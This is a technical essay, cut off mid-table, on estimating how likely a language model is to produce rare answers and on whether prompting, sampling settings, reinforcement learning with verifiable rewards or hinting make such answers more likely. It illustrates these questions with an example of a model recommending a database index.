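An evaluator who has a particular string in mind and can see token probabilities does not need to sample. Multiplying the string's token probabilities gives its exact probability before any cut-off, and this takes no more work for a string with a probability of $10^{-12}$ than for one with a probability of 0.1.

This method gives only a lower bound on an option's probability, because the same option can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model advises adding an index in 20 of every 100,000 answers, but the most common wording of that advice appears in only one of them. An evaluator who scored only that wording would underestimate the advice's probability by a factor of 20. Scoring more wordings raises the bound, but the evaluator seldom knows how much probability is still missing.

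*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* describes a way to reduce the competition between wordings such as "bath" and "bathtub" in multiple-choice tests. The researchers put the answer choices and at least one solved example into the prompt, which removed this competition in most cases but lowered accuracy for some models. The method suits tests that supply the choices anyway, but it would spoil a measurement of how often a model proposes an index unprompted, because the prompt would mention the index.

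Written reasoning makes the underestimate far worse. If $r$ is a line of reasoning that the model writes before its answer, the option's probability is

$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(o \mid x, r),$$

and any one line of reasoning is a tiny part of the sum. Wu and colleagues scored solutions by DeepSeek-R1, another language model, under their base model. They report *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a lower number means more likely text. For questions from a 2024 mathematics competition that the base model could solve and its further-trained version could not, the perplexity was 1.24. That is very low, yet a solution of 1,000 tokens at this perplexity has a probability of $1.24^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-93}$. The base model still found correct answers to these questions by sampling, because it had an enormous number of other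 ways to reach them.

Such scores are more useful for comparisons. For the competition questions that neither model solved, DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.82 under the base model, and the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 to 8.76. The unsolved questions may have harder solutions, so these scores only roughly indicate how far a correct answer is from the model's usual output.

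A better estimate of $P(o \mid x)$ combines sampling and scoring. The evaluator samples many lines of reasoning, computes the probability of the option after each one, and takes the average. This is less noisy than counting how often the option appears, because a line of reasoning that makes the option 10 percent likely contributes 0.1 every time, when a count would usually record zero. The method fails when the reasoning that leads to the option is rare. Suppose the model considers how the database searches the table in only one answer out of 500, and then recommends an index a tenth of the time. The probability is again 0.0002, and an evaluator with 100 samples will probably never see the relevant reasoning.

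### Methods for rare events

Statisticians have long had ways to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe directly, and Wu and Hilton (2024) took up the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw the *input* at random, let the model answer with greedy decoding, and estimate how often its next token is a particular target. For a fixed prompt that probability is either 0 or 1, since greedy decoding always gives the same answer. Their methods could help estimate how many of the possible descriptions of a slow report would lead a model to recommend an index, but not how often one description would do so under sampling, which is the employee's question.

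Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to establish the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

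*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $D'$ that favours those likely to produce the target token $t$, and corrects for the favouritism:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and the last factor is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. If an input is a thousand times more common under $D'$ than under $D$, a hit on that input is weighted by 1/1000. Wu and Hilton built two versions of $D'$, both guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how changing an input token would affect the target's logit.

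*Activation extrapolation* works even when no sampled input produces the target. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target would score highest. The main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so $n$ real vectors yield $n^2$ artificial ones.

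Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the method that recombines vectors. A simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing one well-chosen constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the output. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate.

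Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, keep the same set-up and object to the way Wu and Hilton scored their methods. If $\rho$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, that score is $\rho - \ln \rho - 1$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero has no finite cost. Importance sampling often returns zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The replacement, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, is

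$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt,$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the cost of a zero finite and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Above 1.5, underestimates cost more.

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that five steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of $10^{-5}$. It beat the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombining method could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. That bias suits an auditor looking for dangerous outputs, but someone who relied on the estimates to decide whether to pay for another 10,000 answers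 would waste money.

Importance sampling, at least, can be applied to a single prompt. An evaluator can add a hint about indexes to the employee's question, sample answers to the hinted version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the hinted one. Suppose the hint raises the probability of recommending an index from 0.0002 to 0.5 without changing the relative probabilities of the answers that recommend it. Each of those answers then has a weight of 0.0004, and if 50 of 100 sampled answers recommend the index, the estimate is $50 \times 0.0004 / 100 = 0.0002$. In practice, the weights can vary wildly because each is a product over hundreds of tokens. The method also requires token probabilities under both prompts.

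### How often an option makes the list

When people ask for several suggestions at once, as they often do, the natural measure is how often an option appears anywhere in the list. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a *brand recommendation probability* as the share of repeated lists in which a brand is among the first $k$ entries. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They sent each request to each model 40 times, in separate sessions without web search, and collected 1,200 lists in total.

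The researchers chose which brands to look for mainly from market data, and added others that had come up in trial runs. A list drawn only from the models' answers would have left out the brands that the models never mention. Five drill brands, including DeWalt and Makita, appeared in every list of drills. Craftsman never appeared in those lists, and L.L.Bean never appeared in the lists of hiking jackets, although both are large, established brands.

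A brand absent from all 240 lists in its category could still have an average rate of up to 1.2 percent across the six models, at 95 percent confidence. For any single model, with only 40 lists, the rate could be as high as 7 percent. The study therefore shows that these brands are uncommon in answers to the bare request, but it doesn't establish how uncommon they are.

Malthouse and colleagues then wrote 20 descriptions of buyers for each product, such as a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for field trips, and sent each description to every model twice. Craftsman now appeared in 35.4 percent of the 240 lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4 percent. Prompts that borrowed language from the brands' marketing raised the figures to 81.3 and 88.5 percent. The models could evidently retrieve both brands, so a rate of zero for the bare request did not show that the name was missing from them. The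 35.4 and 5.4 percent figures are averages over 20 prompts with 12 lists each, so Craftsman may have appeared in nearly all the lists for some buyers and in none for others.

Inclusion rates also can't be compared with the probabilities in the database example. Because each list has five brands, the rates can add up to 500 percent, and a brand that always comes fifth has a rate of 100 percent even if the model would never name it as its only suggestion. Malthouse and colleagues therefore also report the average of one divided by the brand's position, counting zero when the brand is missing.

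### What the leading commercial models allow

Counting works with any model that answers questions, but scoring strings and reweighting samples require token probabilities, which developers of the leading commercial models have been withdrawing.

OpenAI gives developers token probabilities for GPT-6 models when reasoning is off, but not when it is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in three of the cheaper models: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But a model may give an option a very different probability when it answers without reasoning, so probabilities measured this way may not apply to the model as most people use it. The November 2026 entry for the newer GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's *Changelog* does not mention token probabilities or sampling settings.

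Google went from offering token probabilities to removing them within about a year. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that developers on Google's cloud platform could see the probability of each chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer writing as J_Kvt later reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned these probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. According to a reply on Google's forum, this was intended for all 3.X models. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google also ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and it has announced that later generations will reject requests that contain them. Google released the first of those generations, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026.

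Even a list of top alternatives is not enough to score a string the evaluator chooses, because the list will usually omit improbable tokens. The evaluator would have to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue it. Google and Anthropic both return an error when a request does this.

For these models, an evaluator can only repeat the request in fresh sessions and count how often the option appears, with an upper bound on its rate if it never does. When the request is for a list, the evaluator can report the share of lists that include the option. These results describe the whole product, including whatever decoder the provider runs, and they can change when the provider updates it. Exact probabilities require a model with public weights, and they are weak evidence about how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude would suggest the same option.

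## Making rare options more likely through prompting and training

The employee can try to raise the chance that any single answer recommends the index, instead of paying for thousands of answers. One way is to change the decoder or the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Another is to train the model, which changes its probabilities for everyone who uses it but requires access to the weights.

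### Raising the temperature

In the database example, the first token determines the option, so sampling at temperature $T$ makes each option's probability proportional to $P(o)^{1/T}$, where $P(o)$ is its probability at temperature 1. At $T = 2$, the probability of the index option rises from 0.0002 to 0.0086, a 43-fold increase.

But the decoder applies the temperature to every token of the answer, including the hundreds that only need to be sensible. Suppose that after the opening token, each step has one sensible continuation with probability 0.9999, and 1,000 implausible tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally. The results for a 200-token answer are as follows.

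| Temperature | Answers that recommend the index | Answers with at least one implausible token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 0.07% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.25% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.86% | almost 100% |

At a temperature of 1.5, only one answer in 400 recommends the index, and nearly every answer contains an implausible token. Adding top-p 0.95 would exclude those tokens, but it would also exclude the index again, because the other three options still account for 99.1 percent of the probability even at a temperature of 2.

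More randomness did not always help in a small test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They gave a model they had trained on mathematics 256 attempts at each of 120 competition problems, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with top-p 0.95. The model solved the most problems at 0.6. The test did not include temperatures above 1. Users of the leading commercial models mostly cannot set the temperature, but they can still change the prompt.

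### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If a user asks a chat model five times for a joke about coffee, it may tell the same joke each time. *Verbalized Sampling*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes adding a sentence before the request: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The model then writes five different jokes, each with a stated probability such as 0.12.

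The paper traces the repetition to the people who rate answers. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further on human ratings. If raters like familiar text, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $P_{\text{base}}$ is the model's distribution before this training, and $\alpha$ measures the raters' taste for typical text. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from $P_{\text{base}}$. The solution is

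$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them. Their probabilities then follow the original distribution raised to a power above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\gamma$ were 2 and the raters considered all four database repairs equally good, the index would fall from one answer in 5,000 to one in 11.5 million. If the raters could tell that the index was better, the exponential factor would push its probability back up.

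To test for this *typicality bias*, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Helpfulness also covers clarity, so part of this effect may be a preference for better writing that is also typical.

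The proposed prompt works around the bias by asking for a list, because even the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes, whereas a request for one joke tends to produce the same joke each time. Asking for each answer's probability as well is supposed to bring the spread of answers closer to the base model's. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, raised human evaluation scores by 25.7 percent and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, although the strongest models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Quality dropped when a prompt asked for too many answers at once, so the researchers asked for a few at a time and repeated the request.

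The model writes the probabilities in such a list as text, and they need not match how often it would give each answer. It could write 0.05 next to an index that it proposes only once in 5,000 answers when asked for a single repair. A more diverse list also doesn't necessarily contain a better option, since five new jokes can all be worse than the old one. Still, the prompt is easy to try, and a list of five distinct repairs has to include some other than a larger server and caching, which make up 90 percent of the single answers in the example.

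### Training on answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the ones that pass. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model samples a group of $G$ answers, often eight. A correct answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer,

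$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation, and moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that raises the probability of answer $y_i$ fastest, so answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. Real systems also limit the size of each parameter update.

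If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean. All advantages are then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The algorithm learns from a problem only when its group contains both correct and wrong answers, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G \approx Gp \quad \text{for small } p,$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem. For the index, with $p = 0.0002$ and groups of eight, this is one group in 625. Even at ten times that rate, as Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates, 98.4 percent of groups contain no correct answer.

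Much of the training data is wasted on weak models because they never solve many of the problems. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained several models with GRPO and measured the share of problems for which each model never sampled a correct answer during the run. The share was 40.2 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, but only 1.3 percent for Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained extensively on mathematics.

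A group without correct answers does not directly make the wrong ones more likely. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so updates from easier problems also change its answers to the harder one. Zhou argues that these updates can make a rare correct answer rarer before training has rewarded it.

Training can also favor an acceptable option over a rare, better one. Suppose the checking program accepts any repair that builds the report in under ten seconds on the existing server. A rewritten query takes eight seconds, and the index takes a tenth of a second. The model rewrites the query with a probability of about 0.1, so 57 percent of groups of eight contain both passing and failing answers. About 99.7 percent of those groups don't include the index, so training on them makes the model more likely to rewrite the query instead.

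Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive how often an update misses a rare correct option in this way. If correct answers have total probability $\mu$, of which the rare option has $\tau$, the chance that a group of $N$ produces an update without containing the rare option is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this probability is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8 and 8 percent for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare option, so the usual sizes in between are the riskiest. Plyusov and colleagues reduce the damage by giving less weight to groups in which many answers are already correct. With groups of eight, this raised the average share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. Their method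 keeps the pass-or-fail reward, which still scores the index no higher than a rewritten query that also passes.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions question by question to find out what training adds and removes. They define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions for which at least one of $n$ answers, sampled with a stated decoder, passes the check. This set depends on which answers were sampled, even though it is called "support".

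Comparing two models gives four categories. The counts below are for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, and are based on at least 1,024 answers per question.

| Category | Base model solves it | Trained model solves it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Yes | Yes | 2,388 |
| Expansion | No | Yes | 48 |
| Shrinkage | Yes | No | 175 |
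| Out of support | No | No | 793 |

Training gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these changes are luck, because a question with a low success rate can fall above the threshold in one run and below it in the next. But if the two models had the same success rates, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, not 48 and 175. Losses also exceeded gains for the other seven trained models, although sometimes narrowly. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions, lost 23 and kept 2,418.

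The same training greatly improved accuracy on the first attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model solved 12 percent of the questions in one attempt and the trained model solved 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved all of them, so training had made correct solutions much more likely, but the base model could already produce them. On the leg-counting task, increasing the number of attempts from one to 1,024 raised the base model's score from 4 to 40 percent, but raised the trained model's score only from 28 to 30 percent.

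The final answers had also become less varied. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of ProRL's final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while the average entropy of its token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Token choices can therefore become more random while the options become less varied, which is another reason to doubt that raising the temperature would help.

Zhou uses the term *pass@k inversion* for training that raises the success rate with one attempt and lowers it with many. After GRPO training on difficult mathematics problems, the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. The share solved within 256 attempts fell much more, by 39 percentage points, on problems that the base model solved less than 10 percent of the time but had more than a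 40 percent chance of solving within 256 attempts.

As a remedy, Zhou first samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, training skips the reward update for that problem and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. This version solved 29.0 percent of problems in one attempt and 73.0 percent in 256. It preserves answers that the model can find in many attempts, but it was not designed to help the model find harder ones. The index has a 5 percent chance of appearing in 256 answers, which makes it rarer than anything in Zhou's vulnerable group.

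Training can avoid such losses. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. With 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model fell below it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the DAPO model scored 40.8 percent with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 and the DAPO model 55.2. Written solutions can contain steps that the model would almost never sample, which may explain the difference.

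### Help with problems the model never solves

If the model cannot find a correct answer to learn from, someone can supply part of one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, do this in rounds. They sample 256 answers per problem to sort the problems by difficulty. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's written solutions to twenty problems, ten that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it does not solve at all. Finally, they run GRPO on problems that include both hard ones and ones the model can sometimes solve. After three rounds, five models together solved 226 of the 538 test problems that their base versions had missed in 256 attempts.

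The total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, from 538 to 350, so 38 previously solved problems must have become unsolved. Gains still far outnumbered losses, unlike in Wu and colleagues' results. The counts for individual models are less reliable than the totals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count is 86 unsolved problems, but the percentages published for the same benchmarks imply about 53. On average, the curriculum raised the share solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Since a teacher wrote the twenty solutions in each round, this is evidence that training with outside help can enable a model to solve new problems.

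Hints require less than a full solution. SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, lets the model write its own hints but needs a reference solution for every training problem. It handles each problem as follows.

1. The model samples eight answers to the bare problem. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as in GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short hint, such as a plan of the steps.
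3. The model samples eight new answers to the problem with the hint attached. If these fail too, it writes a more informative hint, up to a third level.
4. The algorithm computes advantages within the latest group and updates the model, with the hint still in the prompt.
5. After training, the model works without hints.

For the database problem, a weak hint might be "Consider how the database finds this month's rows." If it raised the chance of an index from 0.0002 to 0.1, the share of useful groups would rise from 0.16 percent to 57 percent. A success rate of one half is ideal, and a hint that produced a correct answer every time would be useless because eight equal rewards give no advantage to any answer.

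SAGE reduced the share of problems for which Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct answer from 40.2 to 30.0 percent. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 23.9 percent with SAGE, compared with 21.9 percent with plain GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.3 percent with SAGE and 41.1 percent with GRPO, but SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train it. These averages are success rates for single attempts, so they do not show whether the models can now solve problems they could not solve before.

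Success with a hint may also fail to carry over to the bare problem, because training raises the probability of a solution given the problem and the hint together. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the risk by how much the hint raises the log-probability of a correct answer. They call the average over correct hinted answers the *hint reliance* $\rho$, and prove that

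$$p \ge p_h e^{-\rho},$$

where $p$ is the success rate without the hint and $p_h$ the rate with it. If $p_h$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 2, the success rate without the hint is at least 6.8 percent.

The formula also shows why very rare options are hard to teach with hints. A hint that raises the index from 0.0002 to 0.5 must have a reliance of at least $\ln(0.5/0.0002) \approx 7.8$, however well it is worded. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints that produce mixed groups with low reliance. In practice, they divide reliance by the length of the answer, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The second model's hints are shorter than others and suggest a strategy instead of setting up the calculation, but fewer answers succeed with them. Average accuracy was 24.6 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 44.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly above SAGE for both.

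*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) corrects the update instead. Its hints are the opening parts of a reference solution, and putting a full solution in the prompt raised the success rate on hard problems from 0.091 to 0.790. The method weights each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. This removes most of the credit from answers that copy the hint, but little from those the model could have written unaided. Averaged over correct answers, the ideal weight is the success rate without the hint divided by the rate with it. For an index that goes from 0.0002 to 0.5, that average is 0.0004, so with an exact correction the model would learn almost nothing from the successes.

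Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless made progress on 595 training problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. After their training, the model solved 14.8 percent of them within 16 attempts without a hint, compared with 7.0 percent after plain GRPO. On other problems, the model mostly became more reliable. Its average success rate rose from 27.8 to 31.7 percent with one attempt, but only from 49.6 to 51.4 percent with 16.

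### What a few borrowed tokens can do

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. To find where in the answers the improvement came from, they then tried to reproduce it in the original model by intervening as it wrote.

In the main experiment, both models read the same text at every step. When the two models had different top tokens, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. The program took about 4 percent of all tokens from the trained model, and the success rate rose to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent confidence interval 77.0 to 108.6).

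Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and then let it continue on its own. Its success rate rose to 13.2 percent, an increase equal to 35 percent of the gain. The base model could evidently solve more problems than it did when it started in its usual way.

The rest of the gain was harder to imitate. In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had failed, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement gave a success rate of only 14.7 percent. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a step, but inserting the word at fixed points lowered the success rate to 4.5 percent.

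Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training merely exaggerates the base model's preferences. They used *power sampling*, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to $P(y \mid x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting the changes. This makes likely answers more likely and would make the index even rarer. It can help only if correct answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

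On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, power sampling raised the base model's success rate from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, far short of the trained model's 84.4. On the 2024 AIME, power sampling scored 9.6 percent, compared with 10.0 for ordinary sampling and 16.7 for greedy decoding. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 13.8 percent, better than ordinary sampling but about the same as greedy decoding. Power sampling also left more answers unfinished, so raising the 8,192-token limit might have helped.

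The program borrowed only 4 percent of the tokens, but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it borrowed about 250 per answer, and each one changed the text that the base model continued from. If the base model had given every borrowed token a probability of 0.2, the chance that it would choose all 250 itself would be around $10^{-175}$. It could reach the same result with different tokens, but the low share of borrowed tokens does not show that it often would.

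With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. The combination of the two solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. The trained model's choices therefore seem useful even where its answers have become too uniform, although running two models at every step takes a lot of compute.

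### New options or more probable ones

When a model samples from its full distribution, training never strictly adds an option, because the base model already gave every finite string a positive probability. If the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens, training can add an option by lifting a token above the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used this kind of cut-off (top-p 0.95), so some answers that their base models never gave may have had a probability of exactly zero.

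Usually, though, the question is how much training changes an option's probability, and most of the evidence suggests large shifts among answers that the base model could already reach. The graph-colouring result is the clearest case. The one-word opening also fits this view, because it doesn't change the model. Even for some questions that only the trained model solved, Wu and colleagues found that the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell only modestly, from 1.41 under the base model to 1.28 under the trained one. The best evidence that training can bring new problems within reach comes from methods that show the model a teacher's solution or part of a reference solution.

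No finite number of attempts can fully settle whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more likely to appear. Suppose training raises a problem's success rate from 0.0001 to 0.01. With 1,000 attempts each, the trained model almost certainly solves the problem and the base model has about a 10 percent chance, so training will probably seem to have added something new. With 100,000 attempts, both almost certainly solve it, and the same training seems only to have made success more likely. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the base model had failed all 64 attempts at each of 595 problems. When the researchers tested it again without further training, it solved 4.7 percent of them within 16 attempts.

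Another weakness of very large sampling budgets is that they let a model reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right within 256 attempts, and would almost always get it right within 8,192. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a checker that looks only at the final number cannot distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. Wu and colleagues warn that benchmarks may accept answers without examining the reasoning. The base model may never have really solved some of the questions that the trained model appears to have lost the ability to answer.

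For an employee who asks once, raising the probability that the model suggests the index from 0.0002 to 0.5 is as good as adding a new option. A laboratory that draws 100,000 answers gains little, and it may no longer find other repairs if the same training made them too rare.

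## Options the model ranks low when it sees them

If the employee lists the four repairs in the prompt and the model ranks the index last for speed, sampling more randomly or generating a thousand more suggestions would not help, because the model has already seen the index.

To test for this, an evaluator fixes the list, the criterion and a cut-off for "near the top", then asks the model repeatedly, with the options in random order. The index is low-ranked if it meets the cut-off in fewer than a stated share of trials. With four repairs and a cut-off of first place, random guessing would put the index first 25 percent of the time. A share near 25 percent suggests that the model has no consistent preference, while a share near zero suggests that it ranks the index below the others.

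### Four ways to ask

An evaluator can put the question in four forms. (Researchers also train classifiers to read a model's judgement from its internal states.)

| Test | Question | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judgement | Is the index the fastest repair? | 50% |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is faster, the index or a larger server? | 50% |
| Choice from a menu | Which of these four is fastest? | 25% |
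| Full ranking | Put these four in order of speed. | 25% for first place, 4% for the whole order |

When a yes/no question covers a single option, the number and order of the other options cannot affect the answer, but a model may say yes to almost everything. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge answers to very hard exam questions. About 13 percent of the answers were correct. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91 percent of the correct answers, but only 13 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, no better than accepting answers at random. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87 percent of the time, while the best method in the study scored 85.4 percent.

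A pairwise comparison forces a choice, and asking in both orders shows whether the model favours whatever comes first. If the index beats three rivals in both orders, it has won six comparisons, which a model guessing at random would manage about once in 64 attempts. A menu is closest to how people and agents choose in practice, but the evaluator has to shuffle the options. Only a full ranking shows whether the index came second or last. Wording affects the result in all four tests, for example when three repairs get one line each and the index gets a paragraph about its benefits.

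### Why the tests disagree

When a model scores options one at a time, the scores are often too coarse to separate good options from better ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that such scores bunch near the top of the scale and vary from run to run. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67 percent of pairs tied. GPT-5 could often still identify the better answer in a tied pair when asked to compare the two directly. On 3,662 tied pairs where the study's reference standard favoured one answer, it nearly always made a choice, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent.

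A forced choice can also make a model appear to prefer one option when it has almost no preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. The same models still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often picked a different winner when asked again. Repeating the comparison in both orders helps to distinguish a real preference from a forced one, because a real preference should mostly stay the same.

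A model's pairwise preferences may not form a ranking. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle matters less if its options are about equally good, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for the ranking. If a model wavers between caching and rewriting the query, we can infer little from that about how it ranks the index.

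A model that can pick the better of two options may still fail to pick it from a longer list. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), models that judged the work of research agents were less accurate when they had to find the sound piece of work among four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed piece at a time. A drop is to be expected, because a model that prefers the better option in 90 percent of independent comparisons will prefer it to all of five rivals only 59 percent of the time.

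### Long menus

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, measured how accuracy changes as the number of options grows. In one task the model had to find the relevant passage for a question, and in another it had to choose a medical diagnosis. Each question came with 5 to 160 options, exactly one of them correct, and they extended the diagnosis task to 640.

| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | 640 candidates |
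|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 49.0% |

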